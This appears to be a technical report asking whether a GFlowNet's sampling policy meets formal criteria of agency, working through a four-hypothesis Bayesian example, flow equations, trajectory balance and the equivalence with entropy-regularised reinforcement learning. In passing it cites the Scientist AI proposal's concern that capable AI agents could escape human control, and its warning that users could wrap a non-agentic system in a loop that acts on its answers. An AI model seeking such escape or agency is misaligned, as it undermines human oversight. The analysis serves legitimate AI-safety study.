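# Is a GFlowNet an agent? Formal criteria of agency and goal-directedness applied to its sampling policy

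## How a GFlowNet samples hypotheses

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object piece by piece, such as a molecule, a graph or a scientific hypothesis. Developers train it to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score called the reward. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, introduced the method in 2021 to propose drug-like molecules. Later work has treated it more generally as a way to sample from distributions too large to write out.

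In AI research, an agent is usually a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that very capable AI agents could escape human control. They propose instead building a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it, and they say such a system could use GFlowNets. But in the same passage they describe a GFlowNet as a "stochastic policy" that samples in proportion to a reward function, and earlier in the paper they define a policy as the strategy by which an agent achieves its goals or maximises its rewards. Together, these statements imply that a component of the non-agentic system would be an agent's strategy.

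Reinforcement learning terms such as "policy" and "action" settle very little about whether a GFlowNet is an agent. In a tutorial on the method, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) use both terms but call the actions "internal", since each one adds a piece to something like a thought or an explanation. They also treat the reward as internal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes it from outside. Still, the terms may be more than vocabulary, because Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed how to recast GFlowNet training as a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for randomness. Answering the question requires exact criteria of agency and, before those, an exact account of the sampling policy. A toy example with four hypotheses is small enough to check that account by hand.

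### The target distribution

A hypothesis sampler starts from Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$,

$$P(h\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}.$$

The prior $P(h)$ is the plausibility of the hypothesis $h$ before anyone looks at the data $D$. The likelihood $P(D\mid h)$ is the probability of seeing the data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior $P(h\mid D)$, the plausibility of the hypothesis given the data, is the product of the two divided by a constant that makes the posteriors of all hypotheses add up to one.

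Suppose that a biologist sees a cell make more of a protein and has two candidate mechanisms for the rise, a and b. Either, both or neither may be at work, so a hypothesis is a subset of the two. The prior weights are 4 for "neither", 2 for "a", 2 for "b" and 1 for "both". Each added mechanism halves the weight, as a simple version of the prior in the Scientist AI proposal, where a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state it. The data are quite unlikely if neither mechanism is at work and certain if both are. These numbers are invented for illustration.

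| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Likelihood | Product | Reward R | Posterior R/Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| a | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| b | 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1/2 |

The reward column is the product column multiplied by four to remove the fractions. Only the ratios between rewards matter, so this scaling doesn't affect the posterior. The rewards add up to $Z=8$, and dividing each by 8 gives the posterior. Before the data, "neither" was the most probable hypothesis, at 4/9. The data lower it to 1/8 and raise "both" from 1/9 to 1/2.

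A GFlowNet with this reward should produce "both" in half of its samples and each of the other hypotheses in proportion to its reward. The reward represents prior times likelihood, so a GFlowNet that samples exactly in proportion to it is sampling hypotheses from the Bayesian posterior.

### Amortised inference

With only four hypotheses, we don't need a neural network, because we can turn each score into a probability by dividing it by the sum of all four. With thirty candidate mechanisms, there are $2^{30}$ subsets, more than a billion. In the simplest cases, scoring one subset still takes little computation, but summing the scores of all of them takes far more.

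The older method is Markov chain Monte Carlo. A program moves from one hypothesis to another by small random changes, favouring better scores, until the frequency of its visits matches the posterior. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) notes that when the good hypotheses sit in small clusters far apart, the chain can take exponentially long to move between them. The chain also discards the scores it has computed, though each gives some information about where other good hypotheses may lie.

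Amortised inference pays the cost once, in training a network, so that later answers are cheap. In its barest form it needs two estimates: $\hat\pi(h)$, the probability with which the network produces $h$, and $\hat S$, its estimate of the sum of all rewards. Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal L(h)=\Big(\log\big(\hat S\,\hat\pi(h)\big)-\log R(h)\Big)^2 .$$

If the loss is zero for every hypothesis $h$, then $\hat S\,\hat\pi(h)=R(h)$ for all $h$. The probabilities $\hat\pi(h)$ sum to one, so summing both sides over all $h$ gives $\hat S=Z$, and therefore $\hat\pi(h)=R(h)/Z$. The network has then learned the value of the intractable sum $Z$ without anyone computing it directly.

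How closely a trained GFlowNet matches the posterior depends on whether the good hypotheses follow a pattern it can learn. Jain and colleagues give the example of a grid with clusters of good hypotheses at three corners. A network that has found those three may generalize to a fourth. If the clusters follow no pattern, the network can't generalize this way, and Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) concede in *GFlowNet Foundations* that training would then be as intractable as the search it replaces. The Scientist AI proposal also says that nothing short of trying every theory guarantees that training finds all the good ones. A real GFlowNet therefore samples from an approximation to the posterior, and if it never produces a hypothesis, the reason may be that training missed it. The four-hypothesis example assumes perfect training.

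### Building a hypothesis step by step

Unlike the bare scheme above, a GFlowNet builds $h$ one piece at a time, starting from an empty object and continuing until it takes a special "stop" step. The partly built objects, called states, and the permitted steps between them form the construction graph. Because steps only add pieces, no path returns to a state it has left, so the graph is directed and acyclic.

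In the example, the sampler begins at "start", with no mechanism chosen. From there it can add a, add b, or stop, which yields the hypothesis "neither". After adding one mechanism, it can stop or add the other. Once it has both, it can only stop. Five complete paths lead to four hypotheses, because two of the paths end at "both".

The sampler draws each next state $s'$ from the forward policy $P_F(s'\mid s)$, which gives the probability of $s'$ given the current state $s$. The backward policy $P_B(s\mid s')$ is the probability that the construction reached $s'$ from the predecessor $s$. Most states in the example have only one predecessor, so the backward policy is 1. The sampler can reach the state with both mechanisms through either a or b. The example uses a uniform backward policy, a common choice, which gives each of these routes a probability of 1/2.

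The name of the method comes from a third quantity, the flow. Bengio and Lahlou's paper offers the picture of a stream of particles that all enter at the start and run through the graph to its exits. The flow $F(\tau)$ of a complete path $\tau$ is the number of particles that take it. The flow through a state, or through a step, is the total over all the paths that contain it:

$$F(s)=\sum_{\tau\ni s}F(\tau),\qquad F(s\to s')=\sum_{\tau\ni (s\to s')}F(\tau).$$

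What runs into any state on the way must run out of it again. The two policies are then simply shares of the flow:

$$P_F(s'\mid s)=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s)},\qquad P_B(s\mid s')=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s')} .$$

The flow that leaves the graph at a finished object $x$ must also equal the reward $R(x)$. The total flow at the start then equals the total reward $Z$, and a particle leaves at $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$.

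We can calculate the flows in the example by working backwards from the end. The state with both mechanisms must send 4 units to its exit, so it must receive 4 units, and the uniform backward policy assigns 2 of them to the step from a and 2 to the step from b. State a also sends 2 units to its own exit, the reward of hypothesis "a", so $F(a)=2+2=4$. State b sends 1 unit to its exit, so $F(b)=2+1=3$. The start state sends 4 units to a, 3 to b and 1 to its exit for "neither", so $F(\text{start})=4+3+1=8$, which equals $Z$, as required. Dividing the flow of each step by the flow of the state it leaves gives the forward policy.

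| State | Flow | Stop | Add a | Add b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| a | 4 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| b | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | – |
| both | 4 | 1 | – | – |

The policy samples each hypothesis with its posterior probability from the first table. It samples "neither" with probability 1/8. It samples "a" by adding a and then stopping, which has probability $1/2\times1/2=1/4$, and "b" by adding b and then stopping, which has probability $3/8\times1/3=1/8$. It can reach "both" by adding a first, with probability $1/2\times1/2=1/4$, or b first, with probability $3/8\times2/3=1/4$, for a total of 1/2.

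The policy's first step depends on later rewards. Adding a has probability 1/2 at the start, although hypothesis "a" has a posterior of only 1/4, because half of the flow through a goes on to "both". The sampler doesn't calculate anything about the future when it runs; the future rewards are already built into the flows. Both features matter for the tests of agency later in this report.

The rewards also do not determine the policy. Suppose the backward policy traces three quarters of "both" to a and one quarter to b. The same procedure then gives $F(a)=5$ and $F(b)=2$, and the first step becomes stop 1/8, add a 5/8, add b 1/4. The sampling probabilities are still 1/8, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. *Trajectory balance* (2022) states the general result that each backward policy corresponds to exactly one flow that matches the reward, and therefore to one forward policy. An observer who saw the sampler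 add a more often than b could not tell how much of that came from the reward and how much from the designers' choice of backward policy.

### The trajectory balance loss

Nobody can fill in the flows by hand on a graph with billions of states. Training has to find the forward policy from samples, and Whitammer and colleagues proposed the loss that many later GFlowNets use. Take a complete path $\tau$ from the start $s_0$ through $s_1, s_2,\dots$ to a finished object $s_n=x$. If the flows are right, there are two ways to compute how much flows along it. One can take the total $Z$ and multiply by the forward probabilities of the steps, or take the reward $R(x)$ and multiply by the backward probabilities. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two:

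$$\text{loss}(\tau)=\Big(\log\frac{Z_\theta\;P_F(s_1\mid s_0)\,P_F(s_2\mid s_1)\cdots P_F(x\mid s_{n-1})}{R(x)\;P_B(s_0\mid s_1)\,P_B(s_1\mid s_2)\cdots P_B(s_{n-1}\mid x)}\Big)^2 .$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, which also determine the policies, and $Z_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the total, learned along with the forward policy. If the loss is zero on every complete path, the numerator and denominator are equal on each one, so they remain equal when summed over all the paths that end in $x$. The backward products sum to one, because the construction must have come by some route, so $Z_\theta$ times the probability of producing $x$ equals $R(x)$. This is the same result as in the bare scheme, but it now holds for objects that can be reached by many routes. The backward policy prevents the reward for "both" from being counted twice. Whitammer and colleagues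 prove the result for any positive reward.

Suppose an untrained network gives every available step the same probability, and its estimate of the total happens to be right, $Z_\theta=8$. It then produces "neither" a third of the time. On that path the numerator is $8\times1/3\approx2.67$, the denominator is 1 and the loss is about 0.96. On the route to "both" through a, the numerator is $8\times1/3\times1/2\approx1.33$, the denominator is $4\times1/2=2$ and the loss is about 0.16. The first path is too likely and the second not likely enough, so gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce a loss, lowers the first probability and raises the second. Under the trained policy in the table, the second path has a numerator of $8\times1/2\times1/2=2$ and a denominator of $4\times1/2=2$. The logarithm of their ratio is zero, so the loss is too.

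At each training step, the program samples a path, computes the loss and adjusts the weights. The path usually comes from the current policy or, for exploration, from a more random version of it. Earlier losses checked the balance at single states or single steps. Whitammer and colleagues found that with these losses, information about the reward travelled slowly back along long paths, and that checking the whole path at once made training converge faster in their experiments.

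Very little in this loop interacts with the outside world. The reward is calculated from a hypothesis and a stored dataset, and training changes the network's weights until its sampling frequencies fit the rewards. Obtaining more reward would not help, because a network that always produced "both" would get the highest available reward, 4, on every sample and still have a bad loss. The Scientist AI proposal relies on this isolation when it contrasts its training with that of an agent that alters the real world to raise its reward.

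### What exists, and what the Scientist AI would use it for

Samplers over causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, are the closest thing to the toy example at a useful size. Jain and colleagues describe one by Tristan Deleu and others. It starts with a set of variables and no arrows, then adds one arrow at a time. A mask blocks any arrow that would close a loop, so every intermediate state is a valid causal hypothesis. As in the toy example, the reward is the prior probability of the graph times the probability of the data given the graph. On problems small enough to solve exactly, the sampler's probabilities for individual arrows came close to the exact ones.

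That is good evidence that the method works as the theory predicts, but only for cases where the result can be checked. The first experiments also used only statistical models with a closed formula for the probability of the data. Jain and colleagues list larger graphs and unobserved causes among the open problems. Two years later, the Scientist AI proposal noted that researchers had tried these methods only on theories within one domain, short enough for a network much smaller than those of leading AI systems, and had yet to show how to scale them. When we apply a criterion of agency to a GFlowNet today, we are assessing a modest statistical tool, but the question of interest is what the same design would be at a much larger size.

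The larger design in the proposal has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the observations, each with its posterior weight, and an inference machine averages over those theories to give the probability of an answer to a question. GFlowNets are candidates for both jobs, since they could sample the theories and their training objectives could teach the inference machine to compute the averages. They might also produce the short explanations that the system would use to refine a quick first estimate. The proposal does not depend on GFlowNets, since it also mentions other methods of amortised inference. It treats three properties as necessary for dangerous agency, and calls the whole system non-agentic because the system is meant to lack one of them, goal-directedness, and to have little of another, scope for action. It also warns that users could undo this by repeatedly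 asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, having another program carry out the answers, and feeding the results back in.

### Three things that one might be testing

The warning shows that "Is a GFlowNet an agent?" is several questions, because the answer depends on how much of the surroundings one counts as part of the GFlowNet. This report distinguishes three boundaries for analysis, though the designers don't use these terms themselves.

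In the narrowest sense, the GFlowNet is only the trained network with its weights fixed, called the frozen sampler. In the example, it amounts to the table of step probabilities. The reward shaped the weights during training, but the frozen sampler does not use it when it runs. If the biologist repeats the experiment and gets a different result, the frozen sampler still produces "both" half of the time.

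A wider boundary, the sampler with its training, adds the process that would retrain the network if the reward or the construction graph changed. If new data cut the likelihood of "both" from 1 to 1/4 and leave the other three likelihoods unchanged, the reward for "both" falls from 4 to 1 and the total reward from 8 to 5. After retraining, "both" makes up a fifth of the samples instead of half, and "a" rises from a quarter to two fifths. Unlike the frozen sampler, this larger system responds to changes, though so far only to those that somebody else has made.

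The deployed pipeline also includes the people, laboratories or programs that act on the output and may send results back. Jain and colleagues report a drug-design example in which the developers fitted a model to an initial dataset of 2,000 molecules to predict how well a molecule binds to its target. A GFlowNet used those predictions as its reward and proposed new molecules, a docking simulation scored them, and the scores were added to the dataset for the next round. The binding scores improved substantially over those of the initial dataset. If a laboratory replaced the simulation, the samples would determine which experiments were run, and the results would shape the next reward.

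The criteria of agency will not give the same result for a GFlowNet's fixed policy, the policy together with its training process, and the laboratory that acts on its samples. If the criterion is whether behaviour would adapt under changed conditions, a fixed table of probabilities fails, but the table together with the process that updates it may pass. If the criterion is influence on the world, there is little to assess until somebody acts on a sample. Two people can therefore apply the same definition correctly to "a GFlowNet" and disagree because one means the weights and the other means the laboratory.

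## Utility maximisation and proportional sampling

The classical criterion of agency comes from economics. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered someone who chooses between lotteries, where a lottery $p$ gives each outcome $x$ a probability $p(x)$. They proved that if the person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, some function $u$, the utility, gives each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility

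$$\mathbb E_p[u]=\sum_x p(x)\,u(x).$$

By this criterion, a machine is an agent if it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function $u$. It does not have to calculate $u$ internally.

The most important consistency condition here is independence, which requires that someone who prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ also prefer a mixture of $p$ and a third lottery to a mixture of $q$ and that same lottery in the same proportion. The expected utility of a mixture is then the weighted average of its components' expected utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. An expected-utility maximiser may toss a coin to choose between two equally good options, but it gains nothing by doing so.

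If the utility is the reward $R$, a GFlowNet does not maximise it. In the four-hypothesis example, a maximiser would always draw "both" and collect a reward of 4. A perfectly trained sampler draws "both" half the time, and its average reward is $\tfrac18\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac18\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot4=2.75$. An untrained network that gives every available step the same probability averages about 2.17, so training raises the average, but not to the maximum. This is intentional. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) notes that a policy maximising expected reward would keep producing a single molecule, which is a poor way to fill a batch of laboratory tests when the reward is only a rough prediction of their results.

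As long as the outcomes are the hypotheses themselves, no choice of utility makes the sampler meet the classical criterion more than trivially. The sampler gives all four hypotheses a positive probability, which a maximiser would do only if all four had the same utility. The utility must therefore be constant, and every policy maximises a constant utility.

### The forward policy as a soft optimum

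The best case for calling the sampler a maximiser uses a different objective, taken from entropy-regularised or "soft" reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness. A soft-optimal policy maximises the expected sum of its rewards plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of each choice along the way. The entropy of a choice with probabilities $p_i$ is $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is zero if the choice is certain and $\log n$ if all $n$ options are equally likely. When $\lambda = 0$, the objective is ordinary reward maximisation.

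Tiapkin and colleagues proved that a GFlowNet's forward policy $P_F$ is exactly soft-optimal for a suitable set of rewards. Their Theorem 1 assumes a construction graph, a reward $R$ and a fixed backward policy $P_B$. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ earns $\log P_B(s\mid s')$, and a finished object $x$ then earns $\log R(x)$. Rewards are not discounted, and the entropy weight is 1. The soft-optimal policy is then $P_F$, and its soft value $V(s)$, the expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses from state $s$ onwards, is $\log F(s)$, where $F(s)$ is the flow through $s$.

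The proof works backwards from the finished objects with the soft Bellman equations, which relate the value of a state to the values of its successors:

$$Q(s,s')=\log P_B(s\mid s')+V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{s'}e^{Q(s,s')},\qquad \pi(s'\mid s)=e^{Q(s,s')-V(s)} .$$

Here $Q(s,s')$ is the value of the step from $s$ to $s'$, and $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy. The value of a finished object $x$ is $\log R(x)$, which equals $\log F(x)$. Suppose that $V(s')=\log F(s')$ for every successor $s'$ of $s$. Since $P_B(s\mid s')=F(s\to s')/F(s')$, the first equation gives $Q(s,s')=\log F(s\to s')$. The second then gives $V(s)=\log F(s)$, because the flows out of $s$ add up to $F(s)$. The third gives $\pi$ as $F(s\to s')/F(s)$, which is the definition of the forward policy.

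This holds in the example, where only the step into the state with both mechanisms has a non-zero step reward. The uniform backward policy contributes $\log\tfrac12$ there.

| State | Q of stopping | Q of adding a | Q of adding b | Soft value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | log 4 | – | – | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| a | log 2 | – | log ½ + log 4 = log 2 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| b | log 1 | log ½ + log 4 = log 2 | – | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
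| start | log 1 | log 4 | log 3 | log 8 ≈ 2.08 |

At the start, the three values are log 1, log 4 and log 3, so the soft-optimal policy, like the trained sampler, stops with probability 1/8, adds a with probability 1/2 and adds b with probability 3/8.

Tiapkin and colleagues also show that the soft value of any policy at the start is $\log Z$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of paths it takes and that of the perfect sampler. This divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. In the example, the soft value is 2.08 for the perfect sampler and 1.91 for the untrained network. It is lower for a policy that maximises $R$ by always building "both", at 1.39 if the policy uses the two routes equally often and 0.69 if it always goes through a.

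The match extends to training. When the training paths come from the current policy, the average gradient of the trajectory balance loss is twice the gradient that a standard reinforcement learning method would follow to raise the soft value, with the sign reversed because the loss falls as the soft value rises. Someone who saw only the average weight updates couldn't tell whether the program was balancing flows or maximising a soft return. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) also treats fitting the target distribution and maximising the soft value as one objective.

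### Counting paths

Researchers had earlier believed that this equivalence held only when the construction graph was a tree, with exactly one path to each object. Bengio, Jain and colleagues had proved that on other graphs such a policy samples $x$ in proportion to $n(x)R(x)$, where $n(x)$ is the number of paths to $x$. *GFlowNet Foundations* repeated the point and gave it as a strong reason for using GFlowNets instead of soft reinforcement learning.

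The bias appears in the example once we remove the $\log P_B$ term. The soft-optimal policy then samples each complete path with probability proportional to the reward at its end. The five paths have weights 1, 2, 1, 4 and 4, which add up to 12, and the two with weight 4 end at "both". The policy therefore samples that hypothesis with probability 8/12, or 2/3, instead of 1/2. The entropy bonus causes this error because a second route to the same hypothesis adds $\log 2$ of entropy without producing anything different. The $\log P_B$ term gives a step reward of $\log\tfrac12$, which cancels that gain exactly.

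The bias grows rapidly with graph size. A hypothesis with ten mechanisms has 3,628,800 possible orders of construction, and the uncorrected policy would overweight it by that factor relative to "neither". The original proof was right about the uncorrected rewards, but Tiapkin and colleagues showed that it did not follow that only trees allow an equivalence. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) extended the correction to other entropy weights and showed that only the correction's total along each complete path matters.

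The correction makes it harder to treat the policy as the pursuit of a goal, because it adds a preference among routes to the objective, and the designers supply that preference through the backward policy. The earlier alternative traced three quarters of "both" to a, which gives the route through a a penalty of 0.29 nats and the route through b a penalty of 1.39. This is why the same rewards gave a different forward policy.

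The theorem also requires the backward policy to stay fixed. Many GFlowNets learn it during training, so the step rewards change while the forward policy is learning. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest that this could be read as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other responds to them, but they leave the derivation to future work. For those GFlowNets, it is harder to identify a single objective that the forward policy maximises throughout training.

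### Training a GFlowNet by reinforcement learning

Any reinforcement learning algorithm that can handle an entropy bonus can train a GFlowNet with a fixed backward policy, as *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) points out. Tiapkin and colleagues tested this mainly with Munchausen DQN, which learns the value of each action from stored experience. They compared it with three GFlowNet losses: trajectory balance; detailed balance, which applies to single steps; and subtrajectory balance, which applies to parts of a trajectory, of any length.

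The simplest task was a walk on a two- or four-dimensional grid, with reward peaks of about 2.5 near the corners and wide areas between them worth 0.001. Each method trained on a million paths in each of three runs. With a uniform backward policy, Munchausen DQN converged faster than all three GFlowNet losses. When the backward policy was learned instead, subtrajectory balance converged faster than Munchausen DQN in some cases, but the other two losses were still slower.

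The second task was to assemble drug-like molecules, with about $10^{16}$ states and between 100 and 2,000 possible steps at each one. Munchausen DQN matched the target distribution better than trajectory balance and detailed balance, and about as well as subtrajectory balance, though slightly worse in one setting. It also found more distinct high-reward molecules than any of those three methods. In a third task, with 120-bit strings and 60 target strings, it matched or beat the GFlowNet losses in four of five settings.

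These results contradict earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning did badly. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to setting the step rewards to zero and not holding the entropy weight at 1. A later comparison is less favourable to Munchausen DQN. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies on four RNA sequence design tasks of 90, 90, 78 and 72% for Munchausen DQN, against 87, 88, 82 and 79% for trajectory balance with a learned backward policy.

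That measure of accuracy is a weak test of proportional sampling. It divides the sampler's average reward by the average under the target distribution and caps the result at 100%. In the four-hypothesis example, a policy that always drew "both" would average 4 against a target of 2.75, so its accuracy would be 100%. The comparisons by Tiapkin and colleagues are more informative, because on the grid they measured the distance between the sampler's distribution and the target directly. They make it hard to argue that a GFlowNet can't be an agent because its training differs from reinforcement learning, since an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with the right rewards learns the same policy.

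### Is the reward a utility?

A soft-optimal policy need not be a rational agent's policy in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Their theorem fixes a utility function only up to its zero point and unit, so adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, must leave a rational agent's choices unchanged. As a check, the next table shows what happens when the rewards are changed in these ways and the sampler is retrained each time, so the results apply to the sampler together with its training.

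| Change to the reward | Rewards for neither, a, b, both | Share of "both" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 1, 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| multiply by 10 | 10, 20, 10, 40 | 40/80 = 0.50 |
| add 1 | 2, 3, 2, 5 | 5/12 ≈ 0.42 |
| square | 1, 4, 1, 16 | 16/22 ≈ 0.73 |

An expected-utility maximiser would draw "both" every time in all four rows. Multiplying $R$ by a constant leaves the sampler's probabilities unchanged, but adding a constant changes them, so $R$ is not a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The theorem suggests $\log R$ as a better candidate. Multiplying $R$ by 10 adds about 2.3 to every value of $\log R$, and the probabilities stay the same, as they should. Squaring $R$ doubles every value of $\log R$, which is only a change of unit and should not affect the probabilities either. But the share of "both" rises from 0.50 to 0.73, so $\log R$ also fails as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

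The unit of utility matters because of the entropy bonus. With $\lambda=1$, the policy gives one unit of $\log R$ the same weight as one nat of randomness. Doubling the utility or halving the bonus changes this balance in the same way. *SkillFlow* (2026) states the general rule that, for whole construction paths, raising the reward to a power $\beta$ is equivalent to using an entropy weight of $1/\beta$. On a graph with several routes to an object, one must also scale the step rewards by the new weight. If we halve the entropy weight in the example but not the step rewards, the probability of "both" is 8/14, or 0.57, instead of 0.73.

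A preference for randomness also violates the independence condition. "Neither" and "b" both have a reward of 1, so an expected-utility maximiser with utility $\log R$ would be indifferent between always drawing either one and tossing a fair coin to choose between them. Under the soft objective, the coin toss scores $\log 2$ higher than either fixed choice. No utility over hypotheses can produce that ranking, because the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts.

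The sampler is much closer to a model of choice from psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose an option $x$ with probability

$$P(x)=\frac{v(x)}{\sum_y v(y)},$$

where $v$ measures the strength of each option. Luce's rule fixes $v$ up to multiplication only, and a GFlowNet follows it exactly with $v=R$. The rule also implies that the ratio between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If the biologist rules out "both" and retrains the sampler, "a" remains twice as frequent as "b". The sampler's steps behave differently, because their weights are flows that include later rewards. The odds of adding a rather than b at the start change from 4:3 to 2:1 once "both" is gone.

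Luce's rule gives us a reason not to dismiss the sampler as an agent merely because it chooses at random. Psychologists have long used the rule to describe people, and few of them would conclude that people are not agents. Economists can also derive the same probabilities from a utility maximiser. Suppose that on every draw we add fresh random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each hypothesis's $\log R$, and the maximiser takes the hypothesis with the highest total. It will choose "both" exactly half of the time. The sampler's behaviour is therefore consistent with a utility maximiser whose tastes fluctuate, but also with a device that has no tastes and simply reproduces a distribution.

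### Every policy is soft-optimal for something

The soft criterion has a serious problem, which is that almost nothing fails it. Take any distribution $p$ that gives every outcome a positive probability, and let the utility be $\log p$. Then for any other distribution $q$,

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p]+H(q)=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le 0,$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$. Equality holds only if $q=p$, so $p$ is the unique soft optimum. A loaded die that shows six half of the time, and each other face a tenth of the time, is soft-optimal for a utility in which a six is worth $\log5\approx1.61$ more than anything else. Nobody would call the die an agent.

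The objection applies to whole policies as well. The untrained network produces "neither", "a", "b" and "both" with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. It is therefore a perfect sampler for the rewards 2, 1, 1 and 2, and by Theorem 1 it is soft-optimal for them before any training. Its forward policy has four free numbers, two at the start, one at a and one at b. The rewards and the backward policy together also have four, since the rewards supply three free ratios and the backward policy supplies one number. Every forward policy that gives all available steps a positive probability corresponds to exactly one set of reward ratios and one backward policy, so the equivalence assigns a goal to each of these policies and rules none of them out.

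The classical criterion is just as easy to trivialise if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, because we can then give utility 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. But it has real content once the outcomes are fixed. With the four hypotheses as outcomes, it excludes every policy that mixes options of unequal utility. With the same outcomes and finite utilities, the soft criterion excludes only policies that never take some available step. It would therefore reject a machine that always drew "both", the policy in the example that the classical criterion most clearly accepts.

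A better reply is that the biologist calculates a GFlowNet's reward from a prior and a likelihood before training starts, rather than inferring it from the sampler's behaviour. We can therefore use the theorem to make predictions. For instance, we could work out in advance how the retrained sampler's shares would shift if new data made "both" less likely. We can't use the utility we invented for the die to predict what it would do under other conditions. This reply works for the sampler taken together with its training, but it gives little reason to treat the frozen sampler differently from the die, because the sampler is just as fixed once training ends.

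If a goal is a shorter description than the behaviour, this shows that the behaviour has a simple source, which need not be a goal. In the example the goal is no shorter, since both take four numbers. With thirty mechanisms, the forward policy covers more than a billion states, while a few lines of code might specify the prior and the likelihood, so the goal would be a much shorter description. But the code for prior times likelihood is also a probabilistic model, and any probabilistic model with a short description compresses its own samples in the same way. A more promising approach is to fix a set of candidate utilities in advance and measure how much better than chance they predict the policy, as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) does.

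### Flows from a random policy

He et al. found that in some cases one can also calculate the same flows by evaluating a policy that picks every step uniformly at random. Evaluating a policy means working out the average reward it would collect from each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning alternates evaluation with improving the policy, but He et al.'s method never improves the random policy, which weakens the impression that something has been optimised.

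Their result requires a uniform backward policy, deterministic steps and a reward that comes only at the end. It also places a condition on the graph. Let $A(s)$ be the number of steps that leave state $s$ and $B(s)$ the number of steps that enter it. A path that runs from the start $s_0$ through $s_1,s_2,\dots$ to the state $s_t$ has the branching ratio

$$\frac{A(s_0)\,A(s_1)\cdots A(s_{t-1})}{B(s_1)\,B(s_2)\cdots B(s_t)}.$$

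The condition, which He and colleagues call path-invariance, is that all paths to the same state $s$ have the same branching ratio, which we can then write as $g(s)$. If this holds, we multiply each reward $R(x)$ by $g(x)$ and let $V(s)$ be the average scaled reward that the random policy collects from $s$. The theorem is that $V(s)=F(s)\,g(s)$ for every state. Trees always meet the condition because each state has only one path to it.

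The four-hypothesis example meets it too, although it isn't a tree. Three steps leave the start, two leave a, two leave b, and two enter the state with both mechanisms. Both routes to that state have a branching ratio of $3\times\tfrac22=3$. The states a and b also have a ratio of 3, as do the finished hypotheses "neither" and "both". The finished hypotheses "a" and "b" have a ratio of 6. The adjusted rewards are 3 for "neither", 12 for "a", 6 for "b" and 12 for "both". From a, the random policy collects 12 whether it stops or continues. From b it averages $(6+12)/2=9$, and from the start $(3+12+9)/3=8$. Dividing these averages by the branching ratios 3, 3 and 1 gives 4, 3 and 8, which are the flows through a, b and the start.

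Path-invariance is easy to break. He and colleagues name the grid task as an exception, since fewer steps are available at its edges. Samplers over causal graphs also break it, as an example with three variables X, Y and Z shows. The sampler can stop at any point and may add any arrow that doesn't close a loop, and it is building the graph with arrows from X to Y, from Y to Z and from X to Z. If it adds X→Y and then Y→Z, two steps remain available, including stopping, and the branching ratio of the finished graph is about 11.7. If it adds X→Y and then X→Z, three steps remain available, because the arrow between Y and Z could still point either way, and the ratio is 17.5. The theorem therefore does not cover GFlowNets that sample causal graphs, which are the kind closest to a useful hypothesis sampler.

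Where the theorem does apply, the method seems to work well. On the four RNA tasks it reached accuracies between 98 and 100%, against at most 90% for any other method. It also found more distinct high-scoring sequences on every task (42, 46, 52 and 90, against 34, 32, 31 and 79 for the best competitors). He and colleagues had slightly altered the permitted steps so that the tasks would satisfy path-invariance. Accuracy here is the capped measure that a pure reward maximiser would also pass, so the number of distinct sequences is better evidence that the method did not concentrate on a few of them.

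For the question of agency, a simpler calculation from the same paper matters more than the theorem. He and colleagues compute flows on any graph with a fixed backward policy by repeatedly applying

$$F(s)=\sum_{s'}P_B(s\mid s')\,F(s').$$

This is a weighted sum, and no step in it compares two actions and keeps the better one. It is also the soft Bellman equation from Theorem 1 with the logarithms removed. With logarithms, the sum looks like a softened maximum and the calculation looks like planning, but without them it looks like the routine addition we used to fill in the example's flows by hand. By the random-policy theorem, the flows on some graphs measure only how well a random policy would do.

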